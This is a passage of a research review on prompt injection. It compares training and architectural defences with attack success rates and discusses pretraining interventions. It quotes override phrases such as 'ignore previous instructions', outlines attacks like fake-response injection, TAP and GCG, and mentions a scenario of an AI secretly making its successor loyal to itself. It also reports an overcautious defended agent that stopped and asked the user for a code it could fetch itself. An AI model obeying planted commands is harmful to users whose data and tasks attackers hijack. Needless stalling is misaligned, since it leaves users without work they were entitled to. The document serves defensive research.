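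| The order after "ignore previous instructions" | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| The order after a fake response, with the expected markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Wording that another model refined (TAP) | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised using the model's gradients (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The results for ordinary tuning are relevant to claim B. The first three attacks contain the same command. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions hardly helps the attack, but making the data look like a finished exchange followed by a new request raises the success rate from 6% to 96%. This increase is hard to reconcile with the view, which Chen and colleagues share, that instruction tuning makes models follow instructions anywhere in their input. We would expect it if the model infers what kind of text it is reading, but role confusion explains it equally well, as it does for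 any fake transcript.

The optimised attacks reveal a gap in StruQ's training. The planted instructions in its training data were taken at random from other tasks, so they usually had nothing to do with the prompt. TAP often found commands that fitted the task. When the prompt was to navigate to Hollywood, one injection told the model to print "hacked" to signal that it had arrived. Of the injections that TAP wrote against the StruQ models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the original instruction. The models seem to have learned partly to ignore instructions that are unrelated to the prompt, and an attacker can avoid this by writing a related one.

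GCG is harder to explain this way because it adds nonsense strings that don't obviously suggest any kind of document. It also requires access to the model's gradients, which most real attackers lack. Its success still shows that an unforgeable marker doesn't guarantee safety. Under the earlier formula, such a marker can rule out the command genre only if the model relies on it completely.

### Training against the wrong response

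*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes StruQ's weakness to its training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right response to an input that contains an injection, but a language model has so many possible outputs that this may hardly lower the probability of the response the attacker wants.

SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to each attacked input x. The good response answers the real instruction and the bad one answers the planted instruction. Both come from an existing dataset, so nobody has to label them. The loss is

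loss = −log σ( β × [ log ( p(good | x) / p₀(good | x) ) − log ( p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the model assigned before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. In Llama-7B, the average log probability of the bad response was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

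On Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign reduced the success of static attacks to 0%. The strongest optimised attack succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral and 8% on Llama, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ and 89% and 97% without a defence. Neither model lost quality on ordinary instructions. SecAlign's training used only the same two simple kinds of attack as StruQ's, so the resistance extended well beyond the training examples. This is evidence that post-training can teach more than a list of known attacks.

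The results don't show which part of the formula changed. The model may have become less likely to mistake text in the data for a command addressed to it, or less likely to obey when it does.

Later assessments are less favourable. *SecPO* (2026) concludes that Meta-SecAlign, a larger model trained with an improved version of the method, resists weak attacks but struggles against strong adaptive ones. *SecOPD* (2026) warns that testing with static attack templates overestimates robustness.

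The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the latest version of the model at every step and train it on the results. This takes a lot of computation, because searching for words that fool a language model is much slower than adjusting pixels to fool an image model. The GCG attack can take over 30 minutes per example. According to *SecPO*, which proposes a way to do adversarial training against prompt injection, nobody had previously reported success with it. Earlier defences therefore failed partly because they were trained on weak attacks, and their failures don't establish that stronger training would fail too.

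### Roles or shortcuts

A model can resist attacks without learning to tell roles apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 that they had tuned with data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. Each system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as for specific investment advice, and the user then made such a request. The researchers inserted "Ignore the constraints and give the user exactly what they ask for" either before the user's request or at the end of the system message.

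A model that follows the hierarchy should refuse when the sentence lifting the restriction comes from the user, but comply when it comes from the system message, which has the authority to lift its own restriction. The tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message. Before tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. The tuning therefore made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence. The model seems to have learned to refuse whenever such a sentence appears.

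The test covered only 50 cases, with ten responses to each, and a system message that contradicts itself has no single correct reading. The tuned model was also not OpenAI's own. Still, the result shows how a model could score almost perfectly on an ordinary injection benchmark without using information about where the text came from, because the overriding text in such a benchmark always comes from the less trusted source.

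To see what models use instead, Wang and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each, the user's text could be read either as input for the system's task or as a separate request. For instance, the system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct output was "Hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model on attacks. Because the tuning examples contained none, the model could not succeed by memorising how attacks look.

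The tuned model resisted many attacks, but it relied partly on the type of task to decide which instructions to follow. It obeyed a user's request to check the grammar of "Access Granted", although its system message told it to output those words only for someone who supplied a password. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that system messages had set during training. Swapping the contents of the system and user messages left the model's responses largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data greatly improved its resistance.

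That exposed another shortcut, nearness to the start of the prompt. When the researchers put a few harmless general sentences before the system's main instruction, the model began to follow the user's commands instead. Putting the same sentences after the instruction had much less effect. In a simplified test, the model's success rate fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertion. Meaningless filler had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place. The role probes showed the same tendency in gpt-oss-20b, which treated text near the start as more system-like.

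Developers can fix each shortcut with more data, but another may take its place. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes this likely, because pretrained models pay special attention to the first tokens of a text, and the markers of chat formats are rare in pretraining data. This is one of the few explanations that trace a failed defence back to pretraining, but chat training could equally be the source, as with the role probes' result.

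*TRACER* (2026) found a similar dependence on particular cues. A model trained to resist malicious follow-up messages still obeyed 18% of them, and it obeyed 53% when the same attacks appeared as retrieved text. The theory would predict this gap if the training had changed the weight of particular cues. *TRACER* therefore varies the presentation during training, which may help only with the forms that developers think of.

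### Marking the source on every token

If models rely on shortcuts because the real signal is weak, developers can strengthen the signal. Wang and colleagues did this by leaving a gap in the position numbers, usually of 256 or 512, between the system message and the user's text. If the last system token has position 8, the first user token might have position 521 instead of 9. Attackers cannot move their text to the other side of the gap, whatever words they use.

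The table shows the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted. The first two kinds of attack come from the game Gandalf and the others from Tensor Trust. Extraction attacks are meant to reveal the system message, and hijacking attacks are meant to make the model grant access.

| Attack | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with a position gap | Ordinary tuning with swapped examples |
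|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

The gap helped most with extraction attacks, but on this training set it helped less than adding the swapped examples. Combining the two made the model more robust when extra sentences came before the main instruction, and had little effect on accuracy in ordinary use. A signal that attackers cannot forge is therefore useful, but the model still has to learn from its training data to rely on it.

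*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the difference between instructions and data in the tokens themselves. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally, a word has the same embedding wherever it comes from. ASIDE splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "print" then has a different embedding in a web page than in an instruction. The application decides which tokens to rotate based on their source, so no wording can undo the rotation.

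The rotation preserves the relations between data tokens, so the model can reuse what it learned in pretraining. Zverev and colleagues tuned base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they tuned the same models with special markers and a prompt that identified the data.

The separation test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE's improvements in this score ranged from 12.3 percentage points in Llama 2 7B to 44.1 in Mistral 7B. On a benchmark of commands hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set of attacks adapted from StruQ, it fell proportionally less, from 45.6% to 28.1%, and Llama 2 7B hardly improved.

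Classifiers could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens starting at the first layer in ASIDE, but only after several layers in the comparison models. Giving the planted command the embeddings of an instruction, with everything else unchanged, almost doubled how often the model obeyed it.

That swap changes the apparent source of the command's words at the beginning without changing the words, so it is close to the decisive experiment missing from the work on role probes. It shows that the source signal affects obedience in a model that has one, but not that ordinary models obey planted commands because they misidentify the source.

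Attacks still work against ASIDE even though nobody can forge the rotation. One likely reason is that its training contained no planted commands, so the model had little opportunity to learn to ignore rotated ones. SecAlign supplies such examples, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with other methods. They tested ASIDE only on existing benchmarks, so its resistance to adaptive attacks remains unknown. ASIDE also requires the application to know in advance which text is data, which is easy for an email but harder when a user pastes a document into a chat.

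### Resistance without a loss of usefulness

A defence can also judge each command by what it asks for, regardless of its source. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason in writing before they answer. Each model lists every instruction in its input, checks whether each conflicts with the system message and decides which to follow. On average, the trained models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful content.

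This training could reduce the 2% in the numerical example, the obedience that remains after the model has inferred the genre correctly. But a planted command that fits the system message would pass the check. An email assistant may legitimately forward emails, so an order to forward one doesn't conflict with its general task, and the model has to know whether the user gave that order.

Some of the text in tool outputs is legitimate guidance, so ignoring all of it is not a solution either. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user had asked it to change a password, which required a verification code that the agent could retrieve with its tools. The original model found and used the code. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for it, even though it had been instructed to finish the task alone. This is the side effect to expect from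 lowering the model's prior that any outside text deserves action.

RAISED tries to avoid this by using the original model as the teacher. The model first generates its own tasks, many of which require it to act on information from a tool, and then solves them. It also writes commands to plant in the tool outputs. In training, a copy of the model sees either the clean or the attacked version and learns to match the original model's predictions on the clean one:

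loss = Σ over positions of KL( original model on clean text ‖ trained model on clean or attacked text )

If this worked perfectly, planted text would not influence the output. In the formula, the attacker's cues would have a strength of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Dhouib and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks and compared it with SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign. In AgentDojo, agents handle tasks such as email and banking while commands appear in their tools' outputs. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and the outside text may also contain legitimate instructions. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-12B.

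| Training | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

Both defences stop almost all of these attacks, but RAISED preserves much more of the model's usefulness. Doubling SecAlign++ training on another model, Nemotron, lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also lowered performance on a programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

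In Gemma's early layers, a planted command changed the activations in a similar way with and without the RAISED defence. Around layer 31 of 48, the change was about half as large in the defended model. RAISED therefore seems to leave the early response mostly intact and reduce the command's influence later. That fits the idea that post-training masks an existing tendency, but the smaller late effect could equally mean that the model is correctly disregarding the command.

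The attacks in these tests were static. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, a program that learns to attack a particular model, but in most cases it never found a successful attack to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, because the search may just have been poor. It is still unclear whether RAISED withstands adaptive attackers.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

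*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) gives a less encouraging picture of models without an added defence. In this benchmark, agents carry out 40 realistic computer tasks, such as fixing software, by typing commands in a terminal. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in places such as files, file names and terminal output. Over 26,220 runs with 19 models, another language model judged that the attack had compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of cases. Automatic checks found concrete damage, such as stolen files, in an average of 15.4%.

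| Model | Compromised, according to the judge | Compromised, according to automatic checks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |

The average does not estimate the rate for today's leading systems, because it gives old and small models the same weight as newer ones and none of the 19 is among the most capable models of late 2026. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. The judge also tended to miss compromises that human reviewers noticed.

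The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 22.4% succeeded again. We would expect some of this drop from chance alone, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked the first time. Even so, a success rate measured in one agent may not hold in another.

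Attack success rates against GPT-4o-mini varied widely between tests with different attacks and tasks. OpenAI reportedly trained the model to follow the instruction hierarchy, and in the SecAlign experiments a simple order to ignore previous instructions worked only 1% of the time. On INFUSE, attacks compromised the model in about a third of runs. The two tests differ in many ways, but a hierarchy that stops a crude attack evidently doesn't protect an agent that encounters many plausible instructions.

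GPT-5's failures are especially relevant to claim B. It often treated planted commands in files and tool outputs as necessary steps of the user's task and carried them out along with it. Files that explain how to install or run a program do contain such steps, so a planted command fits in. GPT-5 nearly always completed the user's task, so this looks more like an error about the purpose of a text than a failure to understand the user. The experiment did not compare the same commands in different kinds of file, so it doesn't isolate the effect of genre.

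Much of the vulnerability disappears when a prompt warns the model. On a selection of tasks and attacks that were especially likely to succeed, explicit instructions to resist injection lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. These models can often ignore a planted command but don't do so by default. Like most of the figures above, these come from tests in which the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

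Marking untrusted text in the prompt has less consistent effects. In experiments by Dhouib and colleagues, spotlighting, one such technique, slightly increased attack success on AgentDojo for Gemma, from 39.5% to 43.9%. For the larger Qwen3.8-27B, it reduced attack success from 5.8% to 0.9%, the same rate as with RAISED. A model that can already use signals of where text comes from may need little additional training to benefit from them.

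Determined attackers still get past defences. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dziemian and colleagues on a public competition in which participants broke all 13 models they attacked, including leading systems with defences. Participants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios, but we can't tell from that total how many attempts each success took.

### Can a low rate be good enough?

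The best argument against C is that it may be true only in a sense that hardly matters. RAISED stopped nearly all the static attacks on Gemma with almost no loss of usefulness, and Qwen3.8-27B resisted most such attacks without any added defence. If better training keeps reducing the rate of successful attacks, users may not care whether the tendency came from pretraining or whether some trace of it remains, just as they find spam filters useful even though some spam gets through.

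Attacks that break defended models in research may also exaggerate the danger. SecAlign's 8% is for an attacker with full access to the model and a long time to spend on each example. Someone who plants a command in a web page usually has neither the model's parameters nor a way to observe the result of every attempt.

But even a low success rate can be too high when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that works once will often work again, and attackers can share it. The tolerable rate depends on what the agent is allowed to do, since a single success might add a silly word to a summary or send a company's private files to a stranger.

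Developers can limit that damage outside the model, for example by asking the user to approve sensitive actions, but such controls are not evidence that post-training has fixed the underlying weakness.

The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly the effort needed for a successful attack rises as training improves. Researchers could measure this by training versions of a model for different lengths of time, then letting an adaptive attacker make a fixed number of attempts against each version and gradually raising that number. If each round of training multiplied the attempts needed by ten, the weakness could become negligible in practice without ever disappearing. If a modest increase in attempts always restored the attacker's success, C would be right in the sense that matters to users. Neither result would show that pretraining was responsible, unless models with different pretraining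 responded differently to the same defence.

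## Interventions on pretraining: changing what the model learns about sources and genres

The most direct way to find out whether pretraining causes prompt injection is to change the pretraining, keep all later training the same and attack the resulting models. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Several teams have changed the pretraining data or labelled its sources, but they measured moral choices, jailbreaks or general ability. One team tested source labels against injection, but it added them by fine-tuning models that others had pretrained.

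The pretraining studies are still useful because they show how much of a change in pretraining survives post-training, and whether models learn to use source labels on text.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. The models differed in what their training data said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text without most of the pages that mention AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

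The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the assistant could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
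| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time in the scenarios that the documents covered, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI.

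The effect of pretraining persisted after post-training, but this was a weak test because the safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests rather than the power-seeking and deception in the scenarios. By contrast, developers who train against prompt injection target it directly. Post-training also reversed one of the rankings. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI then chose the bad option less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. If pretraining simply set a prior that later training lowered by a fixed amount, the order should have stayed the same.

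Critics asked whether the same documents would work as well if developers added them later, and in these experiments they nearly did. After post-training, a model trained on the good stories throughout chose the bad option 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in an extra stage, covering the last 1% of training before post-training, chose it 15.2% of the time, with only about a tenth as much of the synthetic text. Tice and colleagues trained just one model per condition, so the two-point gap could easily be chance.

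Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered more. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, each after a special token that marked a change of speaker. The comments were judgments of the preceding text, based on a written set of values. In a model with 3 billion parameters, inserting comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than inserting the same comments at the end. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was about 4 points.

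For jailbreaks, however, adding the comments at the end worked as well or better. Prompt injection is more like a jailbreak than a moral dilemma because an attacker chooses the words, so a late change might also be enough against prompt injection. But when Minder and colleagues replaced the special token with a different label at test time, all their models became much easier to jailbreak.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test from March 2026 on a much stronger model, similar to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the synthetic documents about good behaviour, a second on documents about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. On the original kind of scenario, the three copies still differed in the expected order. In tests with agents, they did not differ significantly on average. In chats,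 both sets of documents tended to improve behaviour, which suggests that training on the subject at all mattered more than whether the AI in the documents behaved well.

Prompt injection does the most harm when a model acts as an agent. If these results carry over, adding many pretraining stories about assistants that ignore planted commands would mostly change how a model answers questions about such commands, and would have less effect on how it acts as an agent.

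### How easily later training overrides the documents

Documents added before post-training can also change what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they were supposed to have. After both were fine-tuned on identical examples, the models had different values.

Training on documents that explain what role tags mean might similarly lead a model trained on the instruction hierarchy to rely on the tags rather than on whether a text reads like an attack, but nobody seems to have tried this.

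Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how fragile such an effect can be. They invented a trading world in which an AI assigns crews to ships' runs, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fairness rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This rate fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

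Ordinary instruction data probably contains many examples that would work against teaching a model to ignore planted commands. Users often paste in an email or a worksheet and want the model to follow the instructions in it, without saying so. A developer who added documents about sources to pretraining would have to check that the post-training data didn't contradict them.

The same result counts against claim C. If pretraining left tendencies that later training could hide but not remove, 164 examples should not have been enough to reverse the model's choices. But 190 million tokens about a fictional charter are very few compared with the requests and answers in trillions of tokens of web text, and a habit learned from that much text may be harder to change.

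### Putting the source before the text

Metadata conditioning gives the model information about each document, such as its web address, before the document itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" at the top of every document for the first 90% of training. The model reads this line but does not learn to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with addresses throughout did worse on ordinary prompts.

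Training with web addresses reduced the data a 1.6-billion-parameter model needed to average 56.7% across ten benchmarks from 240 billion tokens to 160 billion. Most web collections already include the addresses, and using them adds almost no computation.

Under the genre hypothesis, the address helps the model infer a text's genre. A text that begins with the name of Apple's chief executive could be a joke or a biography, and the address makes one of them much more likely. The address also affects how the model behaves after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly. Changing only the address, to that of the message board 4chan, lowered this to 53.6%.

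The address is ordinary text, which is a drawback for security. Invented addresses worked too, including one for a nonexistent quiz site. An attacker who can write "URL:" on a web page can therefore supply a false source, just as attackers now supply a false "User:" label.

A label for trust would also be much coarser than an address. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label and found that only detailed ones sped up training. With full addresses or fine-grained quality scores, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels. Three-level scores made no noticeable difference, and neither did labels that combined a page's topic with one of the genre-like formats from *Organize the Web*.

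A label that says only "trusted" or "untrusted" would therefore probably not speed up training enough to justify adding it. But a model might still respond to it. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which topic and format labels steered a model's output better than web addresses did.

They also tried putting the label after the document, so that the model had to predict it. This sped up training with some labels, but it would also teach the model to infer a document's source from its wording. That is a bad basis for trust, because an attacker controls the wording.

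### Short passages and missing labels

Training a model with labels can make it worse at working without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial grammars, where they knew the hidden property of every text. Each grammar builds a string in five steps, replacing every symbol with two or three others. Each step uses one of two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 grammars.

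They trained small transformers on strings from all 32. In half of the training examples, labels at the start gave the rules for the first step, the first three steps or all five. The labels were blank in the other half and in every test. The models had to complete a string from its first few tokens, and the table shows how often the result was grammatical.

| Steps labelled in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
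|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When the prompt had only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. With longer prompts they caught up, and the models trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with an average like the one Xie and colleagues used, taken over labels j instead of concepts. For a prompt x and a continuation y,

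p(y | x) = Σ over j of p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

Visible labels give the model practice at the first factor, continuing a text of a known kind, but not at the second, working out what kind of text it has. The extra practice helps when the prompt is long enough to make the kind of text easy to identify, but when the prompt is short, the model can't tell what kind of text it has. Results from classifiers trained on the models' activations fit this account. After five tokens, the classifiers could recover the rules no better than chance from the models trained with three or five labels, but did better with the model trained without labels.

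Those models' average loss after five tokens doesn't fit this explanation well. If they could not tell the grammars apart at that point, they should also have predicted the next token less well than the model without labels, but their loss was almost the same. Something the study doesn't identify may therefore also have contributed to the collapse.

An injected command is often a single sentence in a long page. Suppose a model has learned in pretraining to rely on source labels, and an application then gives it a page without one. The model may have enough text to identify the page as a recipe, but it must also determine whether one sentence of a dozen words belongs to the recipe or comes from someone with authority. The grammar study suggests that training with labels could make matters worse in this case.

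The same models predicted the strings considerably better with the labels than without them. A trust label would therefore have to accompany every passage the model reads after release. *TRACER* found something similar in a model that had learned to resist injection in post-training. Attacks in retrieved documents succeeded 5.5% of the time when the documents had their usual wrapper and 11.3% of the time without it.

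Neither study of pretraining labels tested what a model does when the label and the text disagree. The labels in the grammar data were always right, and web text from a site such as 4chan usually reads like other text from that site. A model can predict well in both cases without learning which to rely on when they conflict. In a prompt injection attack, they do conflict, because the text sounds like the user but is labelled as coming from a web page. Labelling the pretraining data would not by itself teach a model to rely on the label in that case.

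### Pretraining on instructions and answers

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, changed the genre of the pretraining text. They collected about 18 million questions and requests from real users and turned them into templates with blanks. Language models then matched the templates to web documents, filled in the blanks and wrote answers with at least 80% of the text copied directly from the document. This produced more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers.

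Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on only such pairs. On MixEval, a benchmark of general knowledge, the model trained on 300 billion tokens of pairs scored 33.0%, compared with 24.0% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary text. A judge model preferred the pair-trained model's answers 63.6% of the time. They did not test prompt injection, so we can only infer how this training affects a model's response to embedded instructions.

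There is a good case that training on this data would make models more obedient, because an answer follows every instruction. The data contains no novels in which one character gives another an order, and no news reports that quote a demand. Ordinary pretraining text is full of commands that the next sentence does not carry out, which is evidence that a command may be part of a story or report rather than a request to the model. Removing such text should raise the prior probability that any command calls for a response. The finished models also gave long answers by default and assigned low probability to short ones, which shows how strongly a single format can shape a model's predictions.

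The layout might teach the model a clearer boundary between requests and other text. Every request follows the word "Instruction" and every response follows the word "Answer", so the model could learn that only text after "Instruction" counts as a request. But the prompt contains each pair without its source document, so the model gets little practice at treating a long text as material to work on. Older methods that put questions at the end of a document provide more of that practice.

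The existing data seems more likely to strengthen obedience than to limit it, because it contains no instructions that a model must read but not obey. A developer could easily change this by inserting some of the billion available instructions into documents, asking a question about each document that is unrelated to the inserted instruction, and keeping the original answer as the training target. StruQ uses the same method in fine-tuning. Comparing models pretrained with and without the inserted instructions would come close to a direct test of whether the mixture of genres in pretraining affects prompt injection.

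### What trust labels would require

A more ambitious proposal is to mark the authority of text from the start of pretraining. Simply labeling every web page "untrusted" would achieve nothing, because training on documents that all have the same label would not teach the model what the label means. Authority also depends on the user's task, so it cannot be determined from the page alone.

Labels would therefore have to distinguish the request, the material and the response within a document. Web text seldom has this structure. A translated letter comes close, because the translator translates the commands in it without carrying them out. Developers would have to generate the other examples. In each one, a labelled request would apply to labelled material containing a command, and the response would do only what was requested.

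The generated documents would probably need worked examples of the rule as well as a statement of it. Baines and colleagues tested whether their model followed two charter rules that appeared in midtraining but not in fine-tuning. Midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53%, and the gain shrank when they replaced worked examples of these rules with general descriptions. A smaller model showed the same pattern. The documents would also need commands worded just like the user's, since those are the cases where the wording and the label disagree.

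At deployment, the label has to come from the application, in a form that no text can imitate. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built such a signal and, unlike the pretraining studies, tested it against prompt injection. They assign each token to one of four sources: the operator, the model itself, the user or outside content. The source changes the token's embedding, as in ASIDE, and also how much attention other tokens pay to it. In a standard transformer, the attention that token i pays to token j depends on the match between their internal vectors h. Zhang and colleagues add a learned term b for the sources r of the two tokens:

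score(i, j) = (h_i · h_j) / √d + b(r_i, r_j)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The term is strongly negative when the model's output attends to outside content, and close to zero when it attends to the user's words.

They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of injections, including kinds of attack absent from the training data. The model also withstood attacks optimised with full access to its parameters. It followed ordinary instructions about as well as the original model, but the ability most at risk is working with outside text, since a model that pays less attention to a web page may summarise it badly.

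All of these results came from fine-tuning existing pretrained models. If they hold up, a model can learn to respect a source label after ordinary pretraining, which counts against claim C and weakens the case for changing pretraining. It is still unclear whether a model trained with the labels from the beginning would need fewer examples or better resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Cost, mixed documents and lost usefulness

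A large developer can afford to add labels. Minder and colleagues ran a classifier over about 500 million documents and had a language model write comments for 51 million of them, which increased the training text by only 0.55%. Comparing different kinds of pretraining is more expensive. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* are small by current standards, yet each took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. This expense is probably why most experiments intervene late in training.

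Documents that mix sources are harder to label. An email may include a forwarded message that quotes a third person, and a tutorial may end with comments from readers. HTML sometimes marks quotations, but people also paste text without marking it as someone else's. In those cases, an automatic labeller would have to guess the source from the wording, and its mistakes would limit how far a model should trust the labels.

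The invented example from the theory section shows how much label accuracy matters. Suppose the odds of a genuine command start at 1 to 19, and an attacker's cues are 1,000 times more likely in a genuine command than in other text. If the label is wrong 1% of the time in both directions, labeling the text as outside text divides the odds of a genuine command by 99, and the model obeys about 33% of the time. If the label is wrong only once in 10,000 cases, the model obeys about 2.5% of the time, close to the 2% that remains with a perfect label. Exact labels in post-training could correct some of the damage, since the source of an application's text is usually known.

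Even a perfect label would not identify which outside instructions the user wants followed. *SecPO* excludes this problem from its definition of prompt injection, along with cases in which the model must infer which text to trust. Zhang and colleagues likewise require that outside text have no influence as an instruction. A model that learned this rule from its first token of training would be useless for tasks that depend on outside guidance, such as following an installation guide. The training documents would therefore need examples in which the user authorizes the model to follow outside instructions, and attackers could imitate those examples.

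*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* offers one hint of how a model might learn a more flexible label.

The 2026 paper uses midtraining documents that discuss an invented "quarantine" token, and its rules for writing them forbid the ordinary word "quarantine" anywhere else in the text. According to Baines and colleagues, this kind of midtraining can shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though the effect is sensitive to the training set-up. Such documents could describe when a model should follow the user's wishes over a source label.

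To test trust labels fairly, researchers could train three models on the same text, with the same number of labelled examples. The labels would appear throughout pretraining for the first model, only in the last 10% of pretraining for the second, and only in fine-tuning for the third. After identical post-training, researchers would attack each model with the labels present, with the labels missing, and with planted text written to sound like the user. If early labels gave no more protection than late ones, developers could leave pretraining unchanged, even if the weakness came from it. If early labels gave much more protection, that would be the strongest evidence so far that pretraining limits what later training can fix.
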